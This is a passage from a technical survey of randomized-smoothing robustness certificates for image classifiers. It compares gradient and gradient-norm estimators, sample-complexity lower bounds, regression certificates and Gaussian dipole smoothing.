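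At α = 0.001 the second term in the bracket is 3.7, while √d is 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet. A 10% error now requires 1.35 million copies for CIFAR-10 and 59 million for ImageNet. These are two to three times the numbers needed for the expected error, and most of the increase comes from having 0.61 in place of 0.25, which appears to be slack in the proof. Higher confidence requires few extra copies; reducing α to one in a million adds about 5% to the CIFAR-10 figure.

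### Ten billion and a trillion

These numbers are far below the best-known estimate. Mohapatra and colleagues write that the sample complexity is "10 billion for CIFAR and near a trillion for Imagenet", and for that reason they give up on estimating the full vector. They don't state an accuracy or failure probability for either figure.

By the bound above, at α = 0.001, ten billion copies would give an error of at most 0.12% of the largest possible gradient on CIFAR-10, and a trillion copies would give at most 0.08% on ImageNet. The looser coordinate-by-coordinate bound would give about 0.6% and 0.5%. Few uses of the gradient at an uncertain input would need this much precision.

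The figures make more sense for very confident predictions. At p = 0.999 the largest possible gradient is only 0.0034/σ, and the same numbers of copies, with ½ subtracted as in the theorem, are enough to measure it to within 14% on CIFAR-10 and 9% on ImageNet. The figures are best read as orders of magnitude for a demanding case. An uncertain CIFAR-10 image needs several thousand times fewer copies, but even that number, 1.35 million, is 13 times the usual number.

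### Why a cleverer estimator still needs a number of queries proportional to d

A counting argument shows that a method better than averaging would still need a number of queries proportional to d, even if it could choose its queries instead of drawing them at random, let each query depend on earlier answers, and process the answers in any way.

When the boundary of a half-space classifier passes through x, the smoothed gradient is 0.40u/σ, where u is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary, so estimating the gradient means finding u. Suppose every entry of u is +1/√d or −1/√d. Two such vectors that differ in at least a quarter of their signs are at least a distance of 1 apart. *Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Zero-Order Stochastic Gradient Estimation* (Alabdulkareem and Honorio, 2020) uses a set of at least (2/√e)^(d/2), or about 1.10^d, sign patterns that all differ this much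 from one another. An estimate whose error is less than half the gradient's length is closer to the gradient for the correct pattern than to the gradient for any other, so it identifies the correct pattern.

Each query returns a single bit. A sequence of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so the method can produce at most 2ⁿ different estimates, however it chose the queries. It can identify every member of the set only if 2ⁿ is at least 1.10^d, which gives

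n ≥ 0.139d.

The bound comes to 428 queries for CIFAR-10 and about 21,000 for ImageNet. Letting the method use random choices and fail half the time lowers it by only one query. An ImageNet network can return any of 1,000 labels, which gives up to ten bits per query, but the bound still holds because a half-space uses only two of those labels.

The simple average needs about 6.3d copies for a 50% error, which is about 19,000 when d is 3,000 and 950,000 when d is 150,000. The counting argument therefore shows that the number of copies must grow in proportion to d, but its lower bound is about 45 times smaller than the number the simple average needs. Every classifier in the set has the same gradient norm, so the argument does not rule out estimating the norm alone from fewer copies.

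### Dimension and accuracy are separate costs

The average also needs 100 times as many copies to make the error ten times smaller. Whether a better method could avoid this depends on what one assumes about the classifier.

For exact half-spaces, some methods need far fewer samples than averaging does when high accuracy is required. *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (2012) gives lower bounds for learning a half-space up to a misclassification rate e, under distributions that include the Gaussian. A learner that receives labels at random points needs at least on the order of d/e labels, and one that chooses the points needs at least on the order of d log(1/e). For small errors, e is proportional to the relative error r of the gradient. Both bounds are linear in d, like the counting bound, but they grow much more slowly as r shrinks than the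 d/r² samples needed for averaging. Binary search comes close to the second bound. It finds where the boundary crosses each of about d lines, and each further query on a line halves the remaining uncertainty about the crossing.

Binary search works only because the boundary is flat, and certification can't rely on that assumption. Suppose instead that the base classifier divides space into tiny cells and, independently in each cell, agrees with a half-space with probability (1 + a)/2 and disagrees otherwise. The smoothed classifier averages over many cells, so its gradient is very nearly 0.40au/σ. Each query now returns a half-space label that has been flipped with probability (1 − a)/2, which carries at most a² bits of information about u. Identifying u reliably still takes about 0.139d bits, so it requires at least about 0.139d/a² queries.

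With a = 0.1, the gradient is a tenth as long and the lower bound on the number of samples is 100 times as large. The number the average needs grows by the same factor. Without assumptions about the classifier, the number of samples needed is therefore proportional to d divided by the square of the absolute error, and the average is optimal up to a constant. Statisticians have studied nearly the same problem under the name one-bit compressed sensing, which recovers a vector from the signs of random measurements when some signs are flipped. The *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) reports that the linear estimator, which also averages the measurement vectors weighted by their signs, matches the information-theoretic rate.

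### Published bounds for gradients from function values

Work on derivative-free optimisation supports the linear growth, though none of its theorems transfers to smoothing without some care. In the closest result, Alabdulkareem and Honorio prove that a method with T noisy values of a function must have an error of at least order √(d/T) in its gradient. Their method of proof carries over to smoothing. It combines the sign patterns above with Fano's inequality, which relates the information in a set of observations to the chance of a wrong guess. The rate is the same as the average's, but the theorem itself does not carry over because it measures error in the ℓ1 norm. An ℓ1 error can exceed the Euclidean error by a factor of √d, so in the worst case the theorem implies a Euclidean error of only order 1/√T, with no dependence on d.

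The proofs also cover finite differences, the classical method of moving one coordinate at a time and recording the change. With a step of h on a smoothed classifier, this method divides n copies among d coordinates, and sampling alone gives it an expected squared error of up to d²/(4h²n). This is d(σ/h)² times the error of the average. The average does better because each Gaussian noise vector moves all the coordinates at once, so every query contributes to the estimate of every coordinate.

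Hikima and Takeda (2025) find the same ordering in *Zeroth-order gradient estimators for stochastic problems with decision-dependent distributions*, which studies an optimisation problem where every function value has its own independent noise. Averaging over many random directions reaches a point with a nearly zero gradient in order d² samples. Using coordinate directions takes order d³, or d^(5/2) if the function is smoother. They note that earlier work found the opposite for noise that is bounded and possibly biased, so the advantage depends on the noise being independent and unbiased, as it is in smoothing.

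In convex optimisation, the number of function evaluations needed can grow faster than linearly with the dimension d. *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2014) compares two kinds of access to a noisy function. If the method can evaluate the function at two points under the same random draw, about d/e² evaluations are necessary and sufficient to come within e of the minimum. If each draw allows only one evaluation, the method needs at least on the order of d²/e² evaluations.

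Certification resembles the second case, since each noisy copy gives one answer, yet it needs only on the order of d samples. This is probably because the two problems estimate different gradients. Optimisation needs the gradient of the original function, so it has to use small steps, and dividing by a small step amplifies the noise. Certification needs the gradient of g, which is already an average over steps of size σ. Pairing would not help here, because two copies that share the same noise and differ by a small step h usually receive the same label. Their labels differ with probability proportional to h, and the difference quotient then has magnitude 1/h, so its variance grows like 1/h as the step shrinks.

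Kornowski and Shamir (2024) state in *An Algorithm with Optimal Dimension-Dependence for Zero-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization* that any gradient estimator built from a constant number of function evaluations has a variance of at least order d. For the problem they study, separate theorems show how the number of evaluations must grow with dimension and with accuracy, and no one had proved a bound that combines the two. The classifier made of random cells gives such a combined bound for smoothing.

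### Averaging back-propagated gradients

All these lower bounds assume that a query returns only a number or a label. But a neural network computes a score for each class before it picks a label, and back-propagation gives all d derivatives of a score with roughly as much computation as a few ordinary runs. If f is the score instead of the label, then ∇g(x) is the average of ∇f(x + ε), so one could estimate it by averaging back-propagated gradients.

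If the slope of f never exceeds L, the expected squared error of this method after n copies is at most L²/n, whatever the dimension. This bound is lower than the error from averaging noise vectors whenever L is below √d/(2σ), which is 28/σ for CIFAR-10 and 194/σ for ImageNet.

However, a certificate needs a proven value of L. In an example from Levine and colleagues of what can go wrong without one, the slope of f in some direction is 2N with probability 1/(2N) and zero otherwise. The mean slope is 1, but there is a 61% chance that all N samples miss the steep part and return zero. The number of samples must therefore grow at least in proportion to the largest slope that f might have. For unrestricted deep networks, computing that slope exactly is NP-hard, and the available upper bounds are usually very large. One could train a network with a small known L, but the main appeal of smoothing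 is that it works for any network.

An error of this kind can also produce a false certificate. Let f rise from 0 to 1 across a flat boundary within a strip of width 10⁻⁶σ, and place x so that p = 0.8. The true gradient norm is 0.28/σ, the largest possible for this p, and the smoothed vote flips at a distance of 0.84σ. With 100,000 copies, there is a 97% chance that none lands in the strip, and every back-propagated gradient is then zero. Inserting zero into the certificate of the previous section would give a radius of 1.27σ, which is larger than the true distance of 0.84σ.

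Standard smoothing uses labels, which are the limiting case where the strip has no width, so back-propagation always returns zero. Replacing the labels with scores gives a useful derivative, but of a different smoothed function, and L is still unknown.

### Rough gradients in attacks and training

Back-propagated averages are still useful when nobody needs a guarantee. Salman and colleagues use them to attack smoothed classifiers and to train better ones. Their attack averages the network's score for the correct class over m noisy copies of the input, takes the logarithm, and differentiates the result by back-propagation. It then moves the input a short way in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats.

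The estimate is biased for any finite m, because the logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms, but it produced their strongest attacks. With one copy, the attack was weaker than an ordinary attack on the base network. It improved as m increased, with no noticeable gain beyond 128 copies. During training, they used one to eight copies on CIFAR-10, where more copies tended to give higher certified accuracy, and only one on ImageNet.

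The same few copies would be useless in the estimator that multiplies noise vectors by function values. For a CIFAR-10 image with p = 0.9, m = 128 and scores close to 0 or 1, the typical error is about 4.6/σ if no constant is subtracted from the function values, while the gradient is at most 0.18/σ. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore at most about 0.04, whereas a random direction typically gives 0.02. This supports their suspicion that high variance made the attack based on function values so weak.

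Attacks and training can tolerate errors in the gradient estimate that a certificate cannot. An attack only needs a direction along which the score falls, and the attacker can check the result by running the smoothed classifier at the new point, so a poor gradient wastes a step but cannot make a failed attack look successful. In training, a poor gradient produces a less effective adversarial example, but the network is still trained on many thousands of others.

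The later certificate also doesn't depend on the quality of these gradients, because Salman and colleagues discard them after training and certify the network from p alone. This training produced the ImageNet gain mentioned earlier, and on CIFAR-10 it raised the share of images classified correctly and certified at radius 1.0 from 22% to 38%. A rough gradient used in training can thus enlarge certified radii indirectly, by changing p.

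### What known structure would change

The lower bound depends on the gradient having exponentially many possible directions. Prior knowledge that rules out most of them reduces the number of samples needed.

In the simplest case, only the part of the gradient within a known subspace of dimension s matters. One can then project every noise vector onto that subspace, and s replaces d in all the formulas above. Mohapatra and colleagues use this for attacks confined to part of an image. For the red channel, s is a third of d, so the estimate needs a third as many copies. The reduction is larger if the base classifier first averages a 224 by 224 image over blocks of four by four pixels. Its answers then depend on only 9,408 numbers, and the whole gradient lies in a known subspace of that dimension. Estimating the largest gradient with a typical error of 10% would take 1.5 million copies instead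 of 24 million. If the classifier also uses finer detail, however, the projection misses part of the gradient, and the estimate is safe only against attacks confined to the subspace.

Sparsity is a weaker assumption because it limits how many coordinates of the gradient are non-zero without saying which ones. In ordinary compressed sensing, about s log(2d/s) random linear measurements are enough to recover a vector with s non-zero entries, according to *Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression* (2012). The logarithmic factor arises because the positions of those entries are unknown. The *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* gives the corresponding quantity for one-bit measurements. The √d in the error becomes roughly √(s log(2d/s)), even for vectors that are only approximately sparse. With s = 100 and ignoring constants, this replaces d = 150,528 with about 800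 on ImageNet, and d = 3,072 with about 410 on CIFAR-10.

A certificate can use these savings only if the gradient is certain to have the assumed structure. This holds by construction for a network that takes only some pixels, or only a reduced image, as input. For an ordinary network, sparsity of the smoothed gradient is a guess. If the guess is wrong, the many small entries that the estimator sets to zero can together have a substantial norm, and the stated failure probability no longer holds.

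## Estimating the length of the gradient instead of the vector

A Euclidean certificate uses only the length of the gradient, so we don't need to estimate its direction. Estimating one number is easier than estimating d of them, but how much easier depends heavily on how we combine the samples. One published estimator needs about 17,000 noisy copies of the image to show that a CIFAR-10 gradient is small, while another needs almost 1.8 billion.

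### Why the estimated vector is too long

Write hᵢ for what copy i contributes to the average, εᵢ(f(x + εᵢ) − ½)/σ². The obvious method averages all N terms and measures the length of the result. The expected square of that length is

‖∇g(x)‖² + (d/(4σ²) − ‖∇g(x)‖²)/N.

Sampling noise is almost entirely perpendicular to the gradient, so it makes the estimated vector longer. With 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet image, the estimate would be longer than any smoothed classifier's gradient can be, even if the true gradient were zero. An overestimate is safe because it only shrinks the certificate, but one this large removes any benefit from estimating the length.

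The squared length of the average is the sum of all the dot products hᵢ·hⱼ, divided by N². Two different copies are independent, so their dot product has expected value exactly ‖∇g(x)‖². The bias comes from the N products of a term with itself, each about d/(4σ²), so an estimator that leaves those out is unbiased. Levine et al. and Mohapatra et al. both do this, but they keep very different numbers of the remaining products.

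### Disjoint pairs

Levine and colleagues divide the copies into n = N/2 separate pairs, compute one dot product per pair and average the results. They do not subtract ½ from f. If W is their average, divided by σ⁴ to put it on the scale of the gradient, then with probability at least 1 − α

‖∇g(x)‖² ≤ W + (4/σ²)√(d ln(1/α)/n).

The theorem requires dn to be at least 2 ln(1/α), which is only 14 at α = 0.001. For smaller dn, the allowance for error is 4√2 ln(1/α)/(σ²n). The proof starts from the product of two independent Gaussian numbers. The product's tails are heavier than a Gaussian's but still fall exponentially. The sum of d such products has a standard deviation of σ²√d, and multiplying by the labels at most doubles the constants. Bernstein's inequality, the standard tail bound for averages of such variables, then gives the result.

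The allowance shrinks like √(d/n), so n has to grow in proportion to d. To show that the norm is below some value τ, the allowance on the squared norm has to be below τ², which takes a number of pairs proportional to d/τ⁴, whereas estimating the whole vector to within τ takes a number proportional to only d/τ².

With enough samples for either method to be useful, estimating the whole vector coordinate by coordinate gives a tighter bound on a small gradient than the pairwise method does. Its squared error is of order d/n, apart from a logarithm, while the error of the pairwise estimate is of order √(d/n), which is larger once n exceeds d. Levine and colleagues reject the coordinate method because its squared error accumulates over the d coordinates, but the d/n rate already includes that accumulation. The pairwise method also wastes most of its data, keeping only 50,000 of the roughly five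 billion pairs that 100,000 copies form.

### Two batches

Mohapatra and colleagues average the terms hᵢ over each half of the copies to get two vectors, A and B, and then take their dot product. The result equals the average of hᵢ·hⱼ over every pair of copies with one from each half. There are 2.5 billion such pairs when N is 100,000, but averaging first means that only one dot product has to be computed.

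To see how the error behaves, write A = ∇g(x) + a and B = ∇g(x) + b, where a and b are sampling noise. Then

A·B = ‖∇g(x)‖² + ∇g(x)·(a + b) + a·b.

The middle term doesn't depend on d because it contains only the noise along a single direction, that of the gradient. In the last term, a and b each have a length of about √d/(2σ√n), where n is again N/2. Two independent random vectors in d dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of around 1/√d, so a·b is about √d/(4σ²n). For ImageNet with 100,000 copies, this is 0.0019/σ², compared with a bias of 0.376/σ² in the squared length of the plain average.

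The theorem turns this into a confidence bound. Let c be the sub-Gaussian constant of one term h, about 0.61/σ², and let L = ln(2/α). Define

q = √(cL/n) and t = c√(√2·dL)/n.

Then, each with probability at least 1 − α,

‖∇g(x)‖ ≤ √(A·B + t + q²) + q

‖∇g(x)‖ ≥ √(A·B − t + q²) − q,

where the lower bound needs A·B to be at least t. These are the published formulas, rearranged and with one correction of scale. Mohapatra and colleagues label their bounds as bounds on ‖∇g(x)‖, but the vectors they average estimate σ²∇g(x), so one has to divide by σ². At σ = 0.25, forgetting to do so would understate the gradient norm by a factor of 16 and could produce false certificates.

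The theorem also requires α to be at least 2e^(−d/16). At α = 0.001, this means d must be at least 122, which is true of any ordinary image. The images on which Levine and colleagues tested their estimator don't meet this condition, because they were MNIST handwritten digits reduced to 7 by 7 pixels. With 49 dimensions, the smallest permitted α is about 9%. The lemma behind the theorem still covers this case, with the larger allowance t = 4cL/n.

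The proof of that lemma mistakenly uses an auxiliary Gaussian vector with half the variance the argument needs, and correcting this multiplies t by √2. The published bound is probably safe in practice, because t is already about eight times the standard deviation of a·b.

The table compares the methods on showing that the gradient norm is at most 0.14/σ when the true gradient is zero. This bound is half the largest norm possible at p = 0.8, and it would raise the Euclidean radius from 0.84σ to about 1.01σ. The figures use α = 0.001 and assume that each estimate takes its typical value. In the vector column, the bound on the norm is the length of the estimate plus the error bound for the whole vector.

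| Input | d | Copies, whole vector | Copies, disjoint pairs | Copies, two batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 MNIST | 49 | 7,200 | 28 million | 5,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 280,000 | 1.8 billion | 17,000 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 13 million | 87 billion | 93,000 |

Correcting the slip would raise the last column by 22% to 38%. The pairwise figures also contain some slack, but removing it would not make the method practical. CIFAR-10 would still need about 98 million copies if the actual standard deviation at p = 0.8 replaced the theorem's constant. Levine and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the concurrent estimator is tighter and that its sample size grows with √d.

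When the true gradient is zero, the two-batch method with the usual 100,000 copies gives an upper bound on its norm of 0.06/σ on CIFAR-10 and 0.13/σ on ImageNet. Disjoint pairs give bounds of 1.6/σ and 4.3/σ, which are useless because p alone already limits the norm to 0.40/σ. Even on the 49-pixel images, the pairwise bound is 0.10/σ with 100 million copies.

### Whether √d is necessary

A better estimator could improve the constants, but no estimator that works from noisy copies can remove the factor √d. The argument compares two classifiers, both with p = 0.5. The first is the earlier classifier made of tiny random cells, each of which agrees with a half-space with probability (1 + a)/2. Its gradient norm is about 0.40a/σ. In the second, each cell's label is a fair coin flip, so the gradient is practically zero.

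The half-space classifier and the coin-flip classifier are hard to tell apart when the half-space's direction is unknown. Averaged over all directions, the chi-squared distance between their answers on N noisy copies is at most exp(N²a⁴/(2d)) − 1. This distance measures how easily data can separate two hypotheses, and it stays small until N reaches the order of √d/a². With fewer copies, a method that often certified the coin-flip classifier as flat would also certify the half-space classifier too often.

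For a gradient norm of 0.14/σ, √d/a² is about 450 on CIFAR-10 and 3,100 on ImageNet. The two-batch method needs 30 to 40 times that many samples, partly because it also has to reach a failure probability of 0.001.

### Upper and lower bounds

The upper bound that a larger Euclidean radius needs is the expensive side of the interval. A lower bound can avoid sampling error that grows with d. For any unit vector u, the slope u·∇g(x) is at most ‖∇g(x)‖. One can therefore choose u from the first batch, as A/‖A‖, and measure the slope along it with the second. Since u does not depend on the second batch, u·B is an ordinary average of single numbers, and

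‖∇g(x)‖ ≥ u·B − √(2c ln(1/α)/n)

with probability at least 1 − α. With 100,000 copies, the square root is 0.013/σ for an image of any size.

The dimension still affects how well u lines up with the gradient. If the true norm is 0.40/σ, this method typically gives a lower bound of 0.37/σ on CIFAR-10 but only 0.15/σ on ImageNet, where the estimate from the first batch points mostly in the wrong direction. A poorly chosen u loosens the bound but does not make it false. The two-batch lower bound is tighter, at 0.39/σ on CIFAR-10 and 0.37/σ on ImageNet.

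No single direction can give an upper bound in this way. Even if the slope along u is small, the slope along any of the d − 1 independent directions perpendicular to u can be large. An upper bound has to rule out a large slope along all of them, which is why the cells example applies to it.

### Other norms and smaller subspaces

Certificates against other perturbations also need ‖∇g(x)‖∞ (for ℓ1) or ‖∇g(x)‖₁ (for ℓ∞). For both, Mohapatra and colleagues average all N terms, take the norm of the average and allow for the sampling error.

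| Quantity | Estimate | Allowance for error | Growth of N for a useful certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ‖∇g‖∞ | Largest entry of the average | √(2c ln(2d/α)/N) | log d |
| ‖∇g‖₂ | A·B | q and t above | √d |
| ‖∇g‖₂ within a subspace of dimension s | A·B after projection | q and t with s in place of d | √s |
| ‖∇g‖₁ | Sum of absolute entries of the average | √(2cd(d ln 2 + ln(1/α))/N) | d |

The allowances for ‖∇g‖∞ and ‖∇g‖₁ come from the same argument. Each norm is the largest slope over a finite list of directions, and a union bound covers the whole list. For ‖∇g‖∞, the list is the d coordinate directions and their negatives. The allowance depends on the logarithm of 2d, so it grows slowly with dimension. With 100,000 copies, it is 0.014/σ on CIFAR-10 and 0.015/σ on ImageNet.

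That error is a fixed absolute amount, so it does not shrink with the entry being estimated. If a CIFAR-10 gradient is as long as possible but evenly spread, its largest entry is only 0.007/σ, too small to estimate well. But the certificate only requires that no single coordinate has a steep slope. A typical upper bound for such a gradient would be about 0.02/σ. At p = 0.8, the slab argument turns that bound into an ℓ1 radius of roughly 1.22σ if p is known exactly, compared with 1.27σ for a slope of zero.

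For ‖∇g‖₁, the list contains all 2^d patterns of signs, and the logarithm of 2^d is proportional to d. Each pattern is also a vector of length √d, which multiplies the error again. The certificate divides ‖∇g‖₁ by √d, which cancels the factor from the length of the patterns but not the one from their number. With 100,000 copies, the error in the resulting slope is 0.16/σ on CIFAR-10 and 1.1/σ on ImageNet. Reducing it to 0.04/σ would take about 1.6 million copies on CIFAR-10 and 80 million on ImageNet, similar to the number needed to estimate the whole vector.

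Mohapatra and colleagues therefore do not estimate ‖∇g‖₁ at ordinary sample budgets, and instead report the Euclidean radius divided by √d as the ℓ∞ radius. This radius is always valid, but it uses no information about the gradient beyond its length. They estimate ‖∇g‖₁ only in a CIFAR-10 test with four million copies, which reduced the error in the slope to about 0.026/σ.

The estimate needs fewer copies if the attacker can change only part of the image. One projects A and B onto the permitted coordinates before taking the dot product, and the dimension of that subspace replaces d. The red channel of a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 coordinates, so the task in the earlier table would take about 11,000 copies instead of 17,000. The reduction is by a factor of less than √3 because q does not depend on dimension. If the subspace is very small, such as the 48 coordinates of a 4 by 4 pixel colour patch,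 the condition on α fails again and the larger allowance applies.

### Sharing the failure probability

Cohen and colleagues use the whole failure probability α for the lower bound on p. A gradient-based certificate is valid only if two estimates are both correct, so Levine and colleagues allow each a failure probability of α/2, which keeps the total at or below α. Both estimates can use the same noisy copies, because a union bound does not require their errors to be independent. An ℓ1 certificate uses three numbers (p, an upper bound on ‖∇g‖∞ and a lower bound on ‖∇g‖₂), so it must divide α among all three.

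Halving the allowance for p slightly lowers its confidence bound, so the final radius is smaller than the plain one if the bound on the gradient adds nothing. Suppose all 100,000 copies receive the same label and α is 0.001. The plain radius is 3.81σ, and with α/2 it falls to 3.79σ. The bound on the gradient cannot make up the difference, because the steepest possible gradient at this p is about 0.0003/σ and the best upper bound available on CIFAR-10 is about 200 times that.

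With two batches and 100,000 copies, even a gradient of exactly zero typically stops helping once p exceeds about 0.97 on CIFAR-10 and 0.93 on ImageNet, because the upper bound on its length is then larger than the maximum that p already implies. With disjoint pairs this happens at every p, even for 49 pixels, so splitting 100,000 copies typically weakens the certificate without any benefit from the gradient estimate.

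The loss is small, however. For a given lower bound on p, a valid upper bound on the norm cannot reduce the radius, so the worst outcome is the plain certificate computed at α/2. When 80% of 100,000 copies agree, using α/2 reduces the radius by about 0.001σ, while a gradient near zero could increase it by more than 0.1σ on ImageNet.

The equal split can also be improved. Both allowances for the norm depend on α only through its logarithm, so giving the norm a smaller share increases them only slightly. With nine tenths of α for p and one tenth for the norm, the loss in the unanimous case would fall from 0.024σ to 0.004σ, while the typical bound on a zero gradient on ImageNet would rise only from 0.138/σ to 0.145/σ.

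Reporting the larger of the plain certificate, computed at the full α, and the gradient-based one would not be valid. The bound on p could fail with probability α and the bound on the norm with probability α/2, for a total of up to 1.5α. But the 100 preliminary copies used to guess the winning class could also be used to choose which certificate to compute. They are independent of the copies that follow, so this choice does not increase the failure probability. If all 100 are assigned the same class, the plain certificate is nearly always the better choice.

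### Estimates for regression

For regression, Zhang and Frank must estimate the variance C of the model's outputs under noise and the norm of the smoothed gradient. They use U-statistics, which average a function of two samples over every possible pair. For the variance, the function is half the squared difference between the two outputs, which gives the ordinary sample variance. For the gradient, it is the dot product of the two samples' values of εf(x + ε)/σ², which gives an estimate of the squared norm.

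This gradient estimator keeps all N(N − 1)/2 pairs, including those within each half that the two-batch method leaves out. The extra pairs reduce the standard deviation of the noise-on-noise part by a factor of √2. Computing the total over all pairs doesn't require billions of dot products, because it follows from the squared length of the vectors' sum minus the sum of their squared lengths.

Their confidence intervals rely on a normal approximation. The upper bound on the variance is

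S² + z√((m₄ − S⁴)/N),

where S² is the sample variance, m₄ is the fourth central moment of the sampled outputs and z is a normal quantile, 1.96 for a total α of 0.1. For the squared norm, they project every term onto the average of all the terms, take the standard deviation v of the N projections, and use an interval of 2zv/√N on either side of the estimate.

Each of the two intervals receives α/2. The certificate uses only the upper end of the variance interval, so an error there has probability α/4 and the total error probability is 0.75α. For the gradient norm, the certificate uses the least favourable value in the interval, as described earlier. However, for the convergence check on a rotated MNIST digit, the paper describes inserting the upper bounds on both quantities, which is not safe in general.

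The normal approximation for the gradient assumes that the gradient is not zero. At zero, the part of the variance that the theory describes vanishes, leaving the noise-on-noise part, whose size is of order √d/N. The interval still covers this part because the average onto which Zhang and Frank project is itself noisy, which inflates v. If the terms behave roughly like Gaussian vectors, this makes the interval about √2 times as wide as necessary when the gradient is small. Zhang and Frank mention that reusing the samples may cause bias, and here that bias makes the interval conservative. The number of samples needed to show that a gradient is small therefore grows with √d in regression too.

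A bigger problem is that the published estimator doesn't subtract the average prediction from the outputs. This matters little in classification, where f is 0 or 1, but an age model may return values near 28 that vary by only one year. Zhang and Frank examine one such case, a 64 by 64 colour photograph (12,288 coordinates) with an average prediction of 28.24 years, a variance of 0.971 and σ = 0.06. The estimator multiplies each noise vector by about 28, so the standard deviation of the estimated squared norm is around 3,500 with 10,000 copies. Subtracting the average prediction would reduce it to about 4 without changing the true gradient.

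The reported numbers fit this explanation. Zhang and Frank take 769 as the reference value of the squared norm, from 10,000 copies. By their own inequality it cannot exceed C/σ², which is 270. Their reference radius for a tolerance of five years is 0.1088, and the formula that uses only the variance gives

0.06·√(ln(1 + 25/0.971)) = 0.1088.

The gradient appears to have contributed nothing to the certificate for this photograph. The interval for the squared norm reportedly contained the reference value in every trial, but an interval this wide would contain almost any value. Estimating the average output from a small separate batch and subtracting it would fix the problem with almost no extra computation.

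The experiments use 10,000 copies per input for predicting the rotation of a digit and 5,000 for predicting age. In a test on a single digit, the estimated radius came within 10% of its large-sample value at 5,000 copies and within 5% at 10,000. These budgets are lower than the usual 100,000 partly because the main comparisons accept a failure probability of 0.1, while classification papers typically use 0.001.

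They are also lower because the guarantee is weaker. The Clopper–Pearson bound on p holds for every N, but a normal approximation can fail badly when outputs are unbounded. Suppose a model returns 0 except on one noisy copy in 100,000, where it returns 1,000. The true variance is 10, but there is a 90% chance that a sample of 10,000 copies contains only zeros. The sample variance and its upper bound would then be zero, and the certified radius would be infinite. Zhang and Frank acknowledge that they do not guarantee validity at any finite sample size.

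When the outputs have known limits, the tighter certificate also uses the average output. For the digit task, they use the sample average without a confidence interval, arguing that its error is small compared with the errors in the variance and the gradient norm. This is a reasonable approximation, but the stated failure probability then covers only the variance and gradient norm estimates.

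## Substitutes for the gradient that avoid its sampling cost

Even the best estimate of the gradient's length needs a number of noisy copies of the input that grows with √d, while the number needed to estimate a probability does not depend on d. A short gradient helps a Euclidean certificate only because it proves that the errors do not all lie on one side of the input. The probabilities of some simple events provide similar information and can be estimated from far fewer copies.

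### Pairs of opposite copies

Levine and colleagues proposed one such method, Gaussian dipole smoothing, alongside their gradient-based certificate. For each noise vector ε, it runs the base classifier on both x + ε and x − ε and uses two probabilities:

C^S = E[f(x + ε) f(x − ε)]

C^N = E[f(x + ε)(1 − f(x − ε))].

A copy is right if it receives the top class and wrong otherwise. C^S is the probability that both copies are right, and C^N is the probability that x + ε is right and x − ε is wrong. These two probabilities add up to p, and the probability that both copies are wrong is 1 − C^S − 2C^N.

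Pairs in which both copies are wrong enlarge the certificate. The two errors lie on opposite sides of x, so a shift towards one is a shift away from the other, and no single attack direction can approach both. For every perturbation of length R, the theorem gives

g(x + δ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(C^N) − R/σ) + Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 + C^S)/2) − R/σ) − Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 − C^S)/2) − R/σ).

The certified radius is the R at which the right-hand side falls to one half.

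To prove this, Levine and colleagues split f into two parts. The paired part is 1 where a copy and its opposite are both right, and the unpaired part is 1 where only the copy itself is right. They find the smallest vote share each part can contribute after the shift. Nothing restricts the position of the unpaired part, so its worst arrangement is the half-space on the far side from the attack, which gives the first term. The paired part must be symmetric around x, so it contains equal shares at positions t and −t along the attack, measured in units of σ. The shift multiplies their combined density by a factor proportional to cosh(Rt/σ), which is smallest at t = 0. The worst arrangement is therefore a slab centred on x, which gives the other two terms. The half-space and the slab never overlap, so one classifier can contain both, and no proof can give a larger radius from these two probabilities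 alone.

At p = 0.8, the radius depends on how many of the errors have a wrong opposite:

| Share of errors with a wrong opposite | C^S | C^N | Certified radius (in σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.10 | 1.01 |
| All | 0.80 | 0 | 1.27 |

In the first row, the second and third arguments of Φ⁻¹ are 0.8 and 0.2. The last term cancels the first, leaving the value-only bound, Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.8) − R/σ). In the last row, C^N is zero and only the slab remains, with 0.1 of the noise beyond each face, so the radius equals the zero-gradient radius. Independent answers on opposite copies would give the 20% row.

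C^N also limits the gradient. The paired part is symmetric, so it contributes nothing to the smoothed gradient, and applying the earlier bound on the slope to the unpaired part gives

‖∇g(x)‖ ≤ φ(Φ⁻¹(C^N))/σ.

Estimating this upper bound takes the same number of copies at any dimension. The bound can be very loose, so this is consistent with the proof that measuring a short gradient takes about √d copies. Suppose the input space is divided into tiny cells and the base classifier is right in a randomly chosen 80% of them. The gradient is then practically zero, and knowing this would let us certify a radius of 1.27σ. But opposite copies land in unrelated cells, so the classifier's answers on them are independent, and dipole smoothing certifies only 0.90σ.

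Dipole smoothing can also certify a larger radius than the gradient-based certificate. The worst classifier for the 50% row has a gradient norm of 0.18/σ, which would give a gradient-based radius of 0.96σ, compared with 1.01σ from dipole smoothing.

The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, and the sampling error does not depend on d. However, N runs of the network give only N/2 independent pairs, and the certificate needs lower bounds on two probabilities, each with a failure probability of α/2. With 100,000 runs, α = 0.001 and p = 0.8, the radius would be about 0.88σ if the network's answers within each pair were independent, compared with 0.83σ for the value-only certificate. If the network were never wrong on both samples in a pair, the dipole radius would be about 0.82σ, so the possible loss is small.

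When every copy is classified correctly, the dipole radius is 3.79σ and the value-only radius is 3.81σ. The difference comes entirely from splitting α. Having fewer independent samples does not reduce the radius in this case. A pair fails if either copy is wrong, and an attack can move toward the errors on only one side of x, so 50,000 pairs bound those errors as tightly as 100,000 single copies do. The method produced modest gains in tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

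### A second noise distribution

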